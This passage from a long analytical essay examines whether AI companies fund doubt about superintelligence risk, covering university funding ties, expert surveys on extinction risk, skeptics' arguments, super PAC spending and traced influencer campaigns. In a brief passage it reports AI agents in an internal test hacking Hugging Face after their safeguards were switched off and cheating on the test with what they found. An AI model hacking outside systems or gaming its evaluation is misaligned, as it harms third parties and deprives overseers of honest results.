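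### Industry money at universities

University researchers could act as a check on the companies' experts, but many of them have received money from the same companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) tried to count how many of the 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ties to 14 large technology companies. They counted grants, awards, funding during graduate study, and jobs, including internships and consulting work.

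Of the 149 professors whose grants could be determined, 77 (52%) had received money directly. Of 148 professors, 125 (84%) had ties of some kind at some point in their careers, as did 32 of 33 who had recently published on the ethics or fairness of AI.

These percentages leave out the more than 40% of professors whose websites gave too little information. If none of them had ties, the 84% would fall to 47%, and the 97% for ethics researchers to 65%. An old internship also counts as much as a current grant. The companies do not seem to have singled out their likely critics for funding, because 58% of the ethics researchers with known funding had received direct grants or awards, the same share as among AI professors in general.

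The study's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla did not accuse technology companies of running a similar project, but they were concerned that money can influence research even if nobody plans it. They wrote that they could not prove intent, since no lawsuit had exposed the companies' files, and that most academics meant well.

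More recent studies give very different figures because they count different things. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined funding acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) looked at where authors worked. Of 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, 28% had an author with a company affiliation, rising to more than a third in 2024. The 10% is a minimum, because authors don't always name their funders and a company's employees may have no grant to acknowledge. The Abdallas' 84% is better evidence of how closely academia and industry mix than of who paid for any particular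 paper.

Bosten and Kleinberg stress that having a conflict of interest does not mean acting on it. The closest evidence on whether money changes what scientists study comes from research on social media. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had authors with industry ties recent enough to require disclosure. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. The ties were unusually common in research on people who share false stories and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is what one would expect if companies preferred to pay for studies of their users rather than their products, but the researchers could not establish that funding had caused it.

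In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team describes how this could happen without any dishonesty. A company funds sincere scientists whose views suit it and leaves them alone. Their careers prosper, so their views become more common and more prestigious without anyone changing their mind. The team calls this industrial selection. It would be an easy way to promote superintelligence skepticism, since plenty of sincere skeptics already exist.

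But *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* describes corporate AI research as concentrating on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on testing before release, with less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Paying for alignment research is unlikely to persuade people that AI will never escape human control. It does, however, encourage them to see the danger as an engineering problem for the companies to solve, as Huang does.

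Academics may hold back without any pressure from a company. Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 academics in university AI networks for *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research*, and several saw the main risk of industry influence as companies losing interest in their work. Think tanks could be tempted to hold back too. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave grants for research on AI's social and economic effects to groups across the political spectrum, from the American Enterprise Institute to the Progressive Policy Institute. Groups that disagree so much are unlikely to reach one convenient conclusion, but each now has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

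### Deep roots, lasting uncertainty and control of the media

The second advantage Baum saw for the doubters was that computer scientists had been skeptical since the AI winters, long before any company had a reason to pay them. Most of the skeptics he described had no industry ties, which would make them more convincing. Many such skeptics remain. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in mid-2024 whether AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 51% agreed, so the doubters on this question were a minority. Only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, but people can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

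Baum also expected the uncertainty to last. Climate scientists can build on simple physics and demonstrate the warming effect of greenhouse gases in a laboratory. Nobody has an equally simple theory of intelligence, and a full test of whether superintelligence is dangerous might itself cause a disaster. So he thought experts were less likely to reach a consensus than they had been on climate change. Progress since 2018 has made it harder to argue that very capable AI is impossible, but it has done much less to settle whether people could control it.

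This matters most when someone demands proof before action. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and several members of Congress opposed a state bill on AI partly because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that too high a standard can block rules that would produce that evidence, such as requirements to disclose problems. They also point out that a good record can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded. In their view, five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had failed to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect. Even so, they warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one camp. Some of these people think, perhaps rightly, that bad rules would do harm.

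Baum also argued that some developers control the channels through which people get their news. Tobacco companies had to buy advertising space, while Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu run services that help determine what people see. Chatbots now give developers another channel. Journalists also give company spokespeople a lot of space. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted, while no one from civil society was among the 25 most quoted people.

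This access has not given the industry a flattering image. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that dark portrayals of the industry are common in the media, and that OpenAI and its allies have been trying to counter them. Critics of AI had also paid for some of the coverage. Of Baum's four advantages, media access has helped the doubters least so far, although the companies could still make more use of it.

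### Reasons a company might hold back

Baum did not think a campaign was inevitable. Shareholders often push companies to protect their profits, but Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Facebook, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin held one at Google's parent company. These founders could resist that pressure, but Baum was not confident they would, because leaders at both companies were already voicing skepticism. Personal wealth also lets technology leaders enter politics without asking shareholders. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections).

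Employees might object too. In 2018 the staff of American AI companies gave mostly to Democrats, while the companies themselves had begun to give more to Republicans. Baum took this as a sign that a company might promote doubt even if the people building its AI disapproved. In May 2026 OpenAI's staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. On June 1 the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), in which it accepted a responsibility to be clear about how it was advocating for its positions. Employees were pleased that it had distanced itself from the super PAC. But Transformer found that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", which OpenAI's account contradicts. It is less clear that the staff changed anything beyond getting the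 company to make a public statement.

Finally, a company might decide it would gain more by sounding worried. Baum compared this to greenwashing, in which polluters advertise their concern for the environment. An executive who speaks gravely about superintelligence may look responsible enough to be trusted without regulation. By 2018, some people already suspected AI technologists of this.

### Why a motive does not prove a campaign

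If the wish to avoid regulation can lead one executive to dismiss superintelligence and another to warn about it, that wish alone doesn't show whether either is sincere. Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely when the explanation is true than when it is false. Huang sells chips, so he has the same interest in public calm whether or not he believes that the chance of the world ending in 2030 is zero.

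Motive can still help decide where to look hardest for payments, coordination and private doubts, because a campaign is more likely in an industry with billions at stake than in one with nothing to lose. But anyone who starts from motive will find suspects everywhere. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded it. Abdalla and Abdalla noted the irony that Google was making the same argument they make about industry money.

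The tobacco industry shows how unreliable the inference can be for any single company. The cancer research threatened Liggett's cigarette business as it did the others', but only Liggett stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting.

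## Establishing what experts agree on and what they dispute

Historians can accuse tobacco companies of manufacturing doubt because the medical evidence was stronger than the companies admitted. Anyone who makes the same charge about superintelligence first has to establish what researchers know and how much they disagree.

Nobody seriously disputes that the leading AI companies are trying to build AGI, which OpenAI has described as its aim for years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw a real risk that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international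 effort to develop ways of slowing that advance. The statement is good evidence of what the companies intend but weaker evidence of how soon they will succeed, since employees may share their employers' optimism. Steven Pinker could plausibly have been unaware of any AGI projects in 2018, but a public figure would have much less excuse for denying their existence today.

It is much harder to establish how likely a catastrophe is, or when it might happen. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from surveys.

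### What AI researchers say about extinction

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led four surveys of AI researchers. The latest took place in 2024, and her team published the results in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences took part, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

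*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 figure is only a little above the top of that range, so it doesn't show that researchers became much more worried in a year.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when Grace's team asked the question in its plainest form, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Writers can truthfully quote the mean to alarm readers or the median to calm them.

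In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The best-known researchers disagree even more than the survey respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction and others include permanent disempowerment, but different definitions cannot account for the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

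### Non-response and framing

A survey can mislead if the people who answer it think differently from those who ignore it. In 2023 Grace's team invited about 20,000 authors from six leading conferences and journals, and 15% responded. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance of catastrophe below 10%, the share giving 10% or more would fall from 38–51% to 6–8%.

That is an extreme assumption, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's own defense of the survey, gives several reasons to reject it. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and her team paid people to take part, so worried researchers had no special reason to answer. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when extinction came up. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines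 also gave a median answer of 5%, so activists are unlikely to have produced the result.

Some skeptics may still have skipped the survey. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoided it because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of nonrespondents. She doubts the share is that high and expects little effect on the results either way.

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was higher, at 10%. That outcome is one kind of AI-caused catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI-caused catastrophe in general. Respondents may have found the catastrophe easier to imagine once the question named a cause.

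Answers about timing varied far more. Grace and her colleagues combined the 2023 forecasts and found a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When they asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. Anyone who quotes a single date from such a survey as the experts' forecast claims more precision than the answers support.

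Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey emphasized "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers are concerned about the danger. They are both right, since an estimate with no mechanism behind it is a poor forecast but can still show that the respondent does not dismiss the danger. Grace treats the answers as rough guesses and thinks they mainly refute the old assumption that nobody who works on AI is worried.

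The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems more reassuring. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". But O'Donovan's team asked researchers for their greatest worry, not for the probability of extinction. AI Impacts also says that only 4% of the researchers the team contacted responded, although AI Impacts is not a neutral judge because it runs a competing survey.

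### Who counts as an expert

The numbers also depend on whom pollsters ask. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace's, and their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. People who are already worried are more likely to attend such an event. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* similarly complained that the organizers of a poll of specialists had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas before polling them.

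The 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had stronger qualifications. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. People who study a danger know the most about it, but those who consider it trivial rarely choose to study it. Researchers who build AI systems have a different bias, since few people choose to build something they expect to be disastrous. No choice of experts avoids both problems, so comparing two results requires knowing who took part in each.

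More recent reports suggest growing alarm. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This is a view about policy rather than an estimate of risk, since someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% might still want to slow down. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

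Careful researchers can also misreport their own findings. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. It asked them to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a scenario of rapid progress, and the average prediction was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario itself, an error that a hostile reader could have mistaken for propaganda. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes how the institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the difference.

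### Why the experts disagree

In 2024 the same institute published an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 22 AI experts and skilled forecasters. The median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds, but the answer to one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

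The skeptics and the worried group agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population, over the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Many of the skeptics therefore accepted that AI could eventually cause a disaster but doubted that one would come this century.

Some disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In a 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This doesn't show that reading more would have worried them, since worried people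 are more likely to read about the subject.

Experts also disagree because they expect society to respond differently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that the risk of a deadly global catastrophe from AI was five times as high if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this was because faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the study's threshold of killing 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That question is largely about politics, so knowing more about computers would not settle it.

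### The skeptics' arguments and the replies

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and getting organizations to adopt it. Adoption, they argue, is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little damage if people limit what it is permitted to do, monitor it, and keep the ability to shut it off.

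The main reply is that an AI system can be dangerous before hospitals and banks adopt it. AI companies can use their own models to automate research as soon as they have them. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and both companies patched the flaws, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of ordinary defenses. The attack shows that harm can come before adoption, but it doesn't show that people would fail to contain a stronger system.

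LeCun's case is more technical. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires, and that human-level AI will need a different design. He expects its builders to be able to write limits into its objectives, and he sees no reason intelligence should bring a desire to dominate. Many researchers have shared his doubts about the present approach. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But they answered before the models of 2026 existed, and the question did not cover new methods.

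Even if LeCun is right about language models, his company is among those trying to build something better, so the danger may only be delayed. His confidence in built-in limits also assumes that designers can specify goals correctly, which people who expect catastrophe deny.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, doubts that anyone is close to building superintelligence. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argues that nobody knows how to build it, that it may be impossible, and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. Newport considers self-improving AI a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to avoid discussing technical details. But he also calls OpenAI's hacking experiments negligent, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and wants someone to intervene.

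One of Newport's readers objected that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, in early 2026 and had improved rapidly since. Another commenter answered that such tests measure well-defined knowledge, not raw intelligence. Still, progress this fast makes it hard to be confident in Newport's claim that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away".

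In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, attacks three premises behind fears of superintelligence. He argues that intelligence is a collection of different abilities, not a quantity on which a machine can overtake people. The obvious reply is that a machine much better than people at a few things, such as hacking, could be dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

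Kaplan also argues that self-improvement eventually reaches a limit. He imagines a programmer who cuts a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth of a second, but who can never make the page appear before the user asks for it. By then, though, the browser is already a hundred times faster. A limit on self-improvement is little reassurance unless it is near human ability, and nothing in the example suggests that it would be.

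Kaplan's remaining argument is that computers have no goals except the ones people give them. He points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not pursue ambitions of their own. They used what they found to cheat on a test OpenAI had set them, after OpenAI had switched off their safeguards and told them to look for advanced attacks. People who fear AI can cite the same facts, because they worry about machines that pursue an assigned goal in ways nobody wanted. Kaplan would call that a bug, which would be an adequate word for a flaw in a browser. The two sides disagree about whether people could find and fix such a bug in a system far more capable than themselves.

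Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many more such objections and answer them. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for example, compared designing safeguards for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already in use and that researchers have published a good deal of safety work. The AI researcher Rohin Shah expected AI to fail in small ways before it failed disastrously, which would let people learn from the early failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system might fail. That uncertainty is a good reason to prepare, but it does not show that Shah is wrong.

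Their catalogue is useful for finding arguments, but not for judging them. They sort the skeptics by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the skeptics are mistaken, and Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%. They promise in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly", but later admit that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic has an ulterior motive. They also use "denialist" for people who reject the danger altogether, and "skeptic" for people who accept some danger but question how large it is. By that standard LeCun is a denialist. In the climate debate, "denialist" describes people who reject well-tested findings, but no comparable findings support the case against LeCun.

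### The comparison with climate science

The scientific consensus that people are causing recent warming is persuasive because of the physics and measurements behind it. John Tyndall measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in 1859, and Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much warming additional carbon dioxide would cause. Later scientists could compare their projections with thermometer readings, as Supran and his colleagues did with ExxonMobil's projections. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues reviewed the abstracts of thousands of climate papers. Of those that took a position on the cause of recent warming, 97% attributed it to people.

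AI researchers have no similar basis for their estimates of extinction risk. They are guessing about an event that has never happened, involving machines that do not yet exist, and nobody can check the guesses in time for the results to be useful. Their answers also depend on how governments and companies will behave. A fairer comparison would be to ask climate scientists how likely warming is to destroy civilization. They would probably disagree widely too, while still agreeing about what is warming the planet.

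The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the closest counterpart to the UN climate panel's assessments. It reviews published research for governments without recommending policies, and its second edition came out in February 2026. The climate panel has called the human influence on warming unequivocal, but the first AI report, in January 2025, recorded disagreement among experts about a loss of control. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

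A company that told lawmakers that AI researchers had ruled out catastrophe would be misrepresenting them, and so would a campaigner who claimed that most of them expect extinction. Someone who only says that superintelligence is far off, or that people will be able to control it, contradicts no established finding. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate for AI catastrophe are both more certain than the evidence allows.

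## Tracing who pays for and spreads doubt about AI risk

In 2018 Baum found skeptics of superintelligence but nobody advertising their doubts. By 2026, technology investors were spending tens of millions of dollars on American elections, influencers were posting tracked links to articles that attacked "AI doomers", and the president was calling the danger a hoax. These activities may be separate, although they look like parts of one campaign. Finding out requires tracing the money, reading the messages and checking whether the money paid for them.

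In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who had doubted the danger for years, so the companies did not need to create skeptics. Y Combinator, which invests in startups, told lawmakers that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people might misuse their software. Wiener replied that the criminal penalty was for lying to the state. They were disagreeing about the bill's text, which anyone could read, rather than about whether AI was dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

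### Leading the Future and its donors

Less than a year later, opponents of such laws had a national organization. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future was starting with $100 million to spend on campaign donations and digital advertisements for AI-friendly candidates of both parties. The PAC's views on regulation matched those of David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who favored leaving the industry largely alone.

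Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had built to reward its friends in Congress and punish its critics. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, points out that some of the same people were involved. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffat, had been Fairshake's main spokesman. Chris Lehane, now at OpenAI, had helped create Fairshake.

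Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so this part of the funding is easy to trace. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites filings showing that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, gave $25 million each. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million also put them among the largest donors. Nonzero also names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, as a backer.

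Funding is harder to trace for Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to the super PAC Leading the Future, because it is a dark-money group and doesn't have to name its donors. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told Transformer by text message in May 2026 that four separate entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

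These statements may be compatible. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future "funds my crew", so he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president, Greg Brockman, who donated to the super PAC. But he described the funders as corporate and said they all had a say. Public evidence shows that Brockman paid for the network and that the nonprofit's director thought of OpenAI as a funder. It is not known whether any of OpenAI's own money reached the nonprofit.

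Lehane's role is also only partly documented. OpenAI acknowledges that people setting up the super PAC consulted him, and says he has no current involvement. Transformer reports that people in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither organization denied this when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, since press offices often decline to answer questions. A policy strategist quoted by Obsolete says congressional staff say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, these staff treat the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's, whether or not the company directs it.

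Another way to look for influence is to compare changes in position. In spring 2026 OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Build American AI then endorsed SB 315 too, after it had passed. Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI, after spending millions of dollars against one of its authors. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI having influence over the group, but also with a simpler explanation, that lobbyists stopped fighting bills they had already lost. a16z did not change position with them, since another group it backs opposed both measures.

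### What the money bought

Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. His Democratic primary in June became the most expensive fight over AI in the election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival Anthropic-backed network that wants stricter rules, together spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42%, on Bores alone.

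Most of the money supported Bores, so this was not a case of the industry outspending a critic. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against him at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million, which together come to slightly more than Sledge's total. Bores finished second, so Leading the Future got the defeat it sought, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

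After that the network grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on that election, and two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left.

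Super PACs on both sides of the AI fight spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) combines this figure with the cryptocurrency industry's much larger spending and finds that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. White also warns against judging such groups by their win rates. Fairshake boasted of winning 86 of 93 races, but it had put money into 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, and it won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

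The money may still have had an effect despite these defeats. A legislator might drop a bill because she fears the next $8 million will be spent against her, and the election results would not reflect that decision. The filings can show who paid and how much, but the effect of the threat alone is unknown.

### What the advertisements said

Someone could read all of these filings without finding any manufactured doubt. A super PAC that wants weaker rules may say that AI is harmless, but it can also talk about jobs, China, or the former employer of a candidate it opposes.

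Most of Leading the Future's known statements belong to the second kind. In 2025 it and Build American AI spent $10 million calling for a federal law to override state AI laws. Someone terrified of superintelligence could agree with that position, since it concerns which government should regulate AI. Although Palantir's co-founder supports Leading the Future, one of the group's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software American immigration agents use. The attack had nothing to do with whether AI could escape human control. Lehane's earlier cryptocurrency super PAC similarly used attacks that never mentioned cryptocurrency, as Obsolete notes.

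Build American AI also paid to influence opinion outside elections. The journalist Taylor Lorenz discovered the campaign when a marketing agency offered her money to take part, and she reported on it in WIRED in May 2026. Agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat to Americans. The agency running the campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto. The message was that America should hurry, which people can accept while believing that AI is dangerous, but it directs their fear towards Beijing and away from the companies building the technology.

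The electoral advertising is therefore better described as lobbying. Some of the industry's other messages come closer to manufactured doubt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that super PACs backed by technology companies and their leaders have called people in AI safety "doomers" and accused them of impeding American progress and promoting rules that favor Anthropic. Nonzero infers from Leamer's posts that part of his job is to make influential critics of AI look bad. Labels such as "doomer" encourage people to dismiss a warning without examining it. But calling someone a doomer is not a false claim about the evidence, and politicians have long called their opponents alarmists.

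### Following a link back to a marketing firm

Advertisements have to name whoever paid for them, but an influencer paid to endorse an article may look like anyone else with an opinion. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November 2026, Philip Dowdell found a way to connect posts by different people to one marketing firm, Urban Legend. Model Republic has a side in this dispute because it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. However, other people can repeat Dowdell's steps, so his method matters more than the publication's reputation.

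1. **Collect the links.** Dowdell searched X for posts with shortened links, most of them made with the service Bitly. When a reader clicks on one, the browser usually passes through an intermediate address before it reaches the article. This takes a fraction of a second, so the reader is unlikely to notice.
2. **Read the intermediate address.** It was usually mycreator.studio, followed by a code that identified the influencer and the campaign. Such a code allows a firm to count how many clicks, sign-ups or donations each influencer produces. Tracking clicks is routine online, but here an intermediary was doing it, not the site where the reader ended up.
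3. **Find out who uses that address.** In 2022 WIRED had identified another web domain, exc.to, as Urban Legend's. Links from exc.to were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, and an influencer who confirmed a contract with the firm had used them. Many of the newer links also end in a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the traffic. Dowdell found none that named a different source without naming Urban Legend too.
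4. **Look for evidence of payment.** An archived copy of the firm's web application from December 2023 contains its terms, which promise influencers "fees for Conversions", meaning clicks or other actions that the firm can count. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links invited followers to become paid influencers and gave them a link to sign up with Urban Legend.
5. **Sort the posts by destination.** Dowdell counted each promoted web page as a separate campaign.

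He found more than 8,000 posts that had passed through mycreator.studio, most of them not about AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, and more than 80 influencers on X took part in them over more than a year.

The evidence that these posts came through Urban Legend is strong. The 80 people who posted them are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same obscure tracking service, and many of the links contain the firm's name. It is reasonable to infer that they were paid, but Dowdell has only the firm's terms and one influencer's invitation, not receipts. Because the firm pays by results, some posts may have earned nothing.

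Urban Legend's clients are mostly unknown. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Sacks. That suggests a connection to the group, but anybody who liked the articles could have paid to spread them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Some of the articles also appear to have been paid for. The website Trending Politics had categorized as sponsored four of the five pieces that the influencers promoted. Upward News, which sells advertisements in the form of articles, ran an unsigned piece praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. The speed suggests that someone planned the article and its promotion together, but it doesn't show who paid for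 them.

The campaigns also differ in their messages. The most common ones either accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke" or supported the administration's position on China and chips. Others attacked "AI doomers" or argued against regulation, and three took a cautious view of AI. A network run for OpenAI's benefit would be unlikely to call OpenAI woke, so Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims. The two dozen campaigns were therefore not all attempts to deny that AI could kill people.

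Before Dowdell traced the links, investigators had relied on similar wording. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers were making suspiciously similar arguments against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would stop exports of advanced AI chips to China. Johnston presented the similarities only as hints of coordination, which is appropriate because people with the same politics copy one another without being paid. A shared tracking code is better evidence than a shared phrase, since sincere enthusiasts have no reason to use one.

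### Imitation critics and invented citizens

In June 2026, Lorenz and Johnston reported in User Mag, Lorenz's newsletter, that they had connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. One was called "Doomers are dumb", and the other, "John Doomer", imitated a frightened opponent of AI.

According to Obsolete, the John Doomer account claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems. It also answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later someone attacked the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though nothing suggests that the attacker had seen the post. People associated with the super PAC blamed inflammatory language by critics of AI for attacks on Altman,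 although an account linked to their own network had been posting such language.

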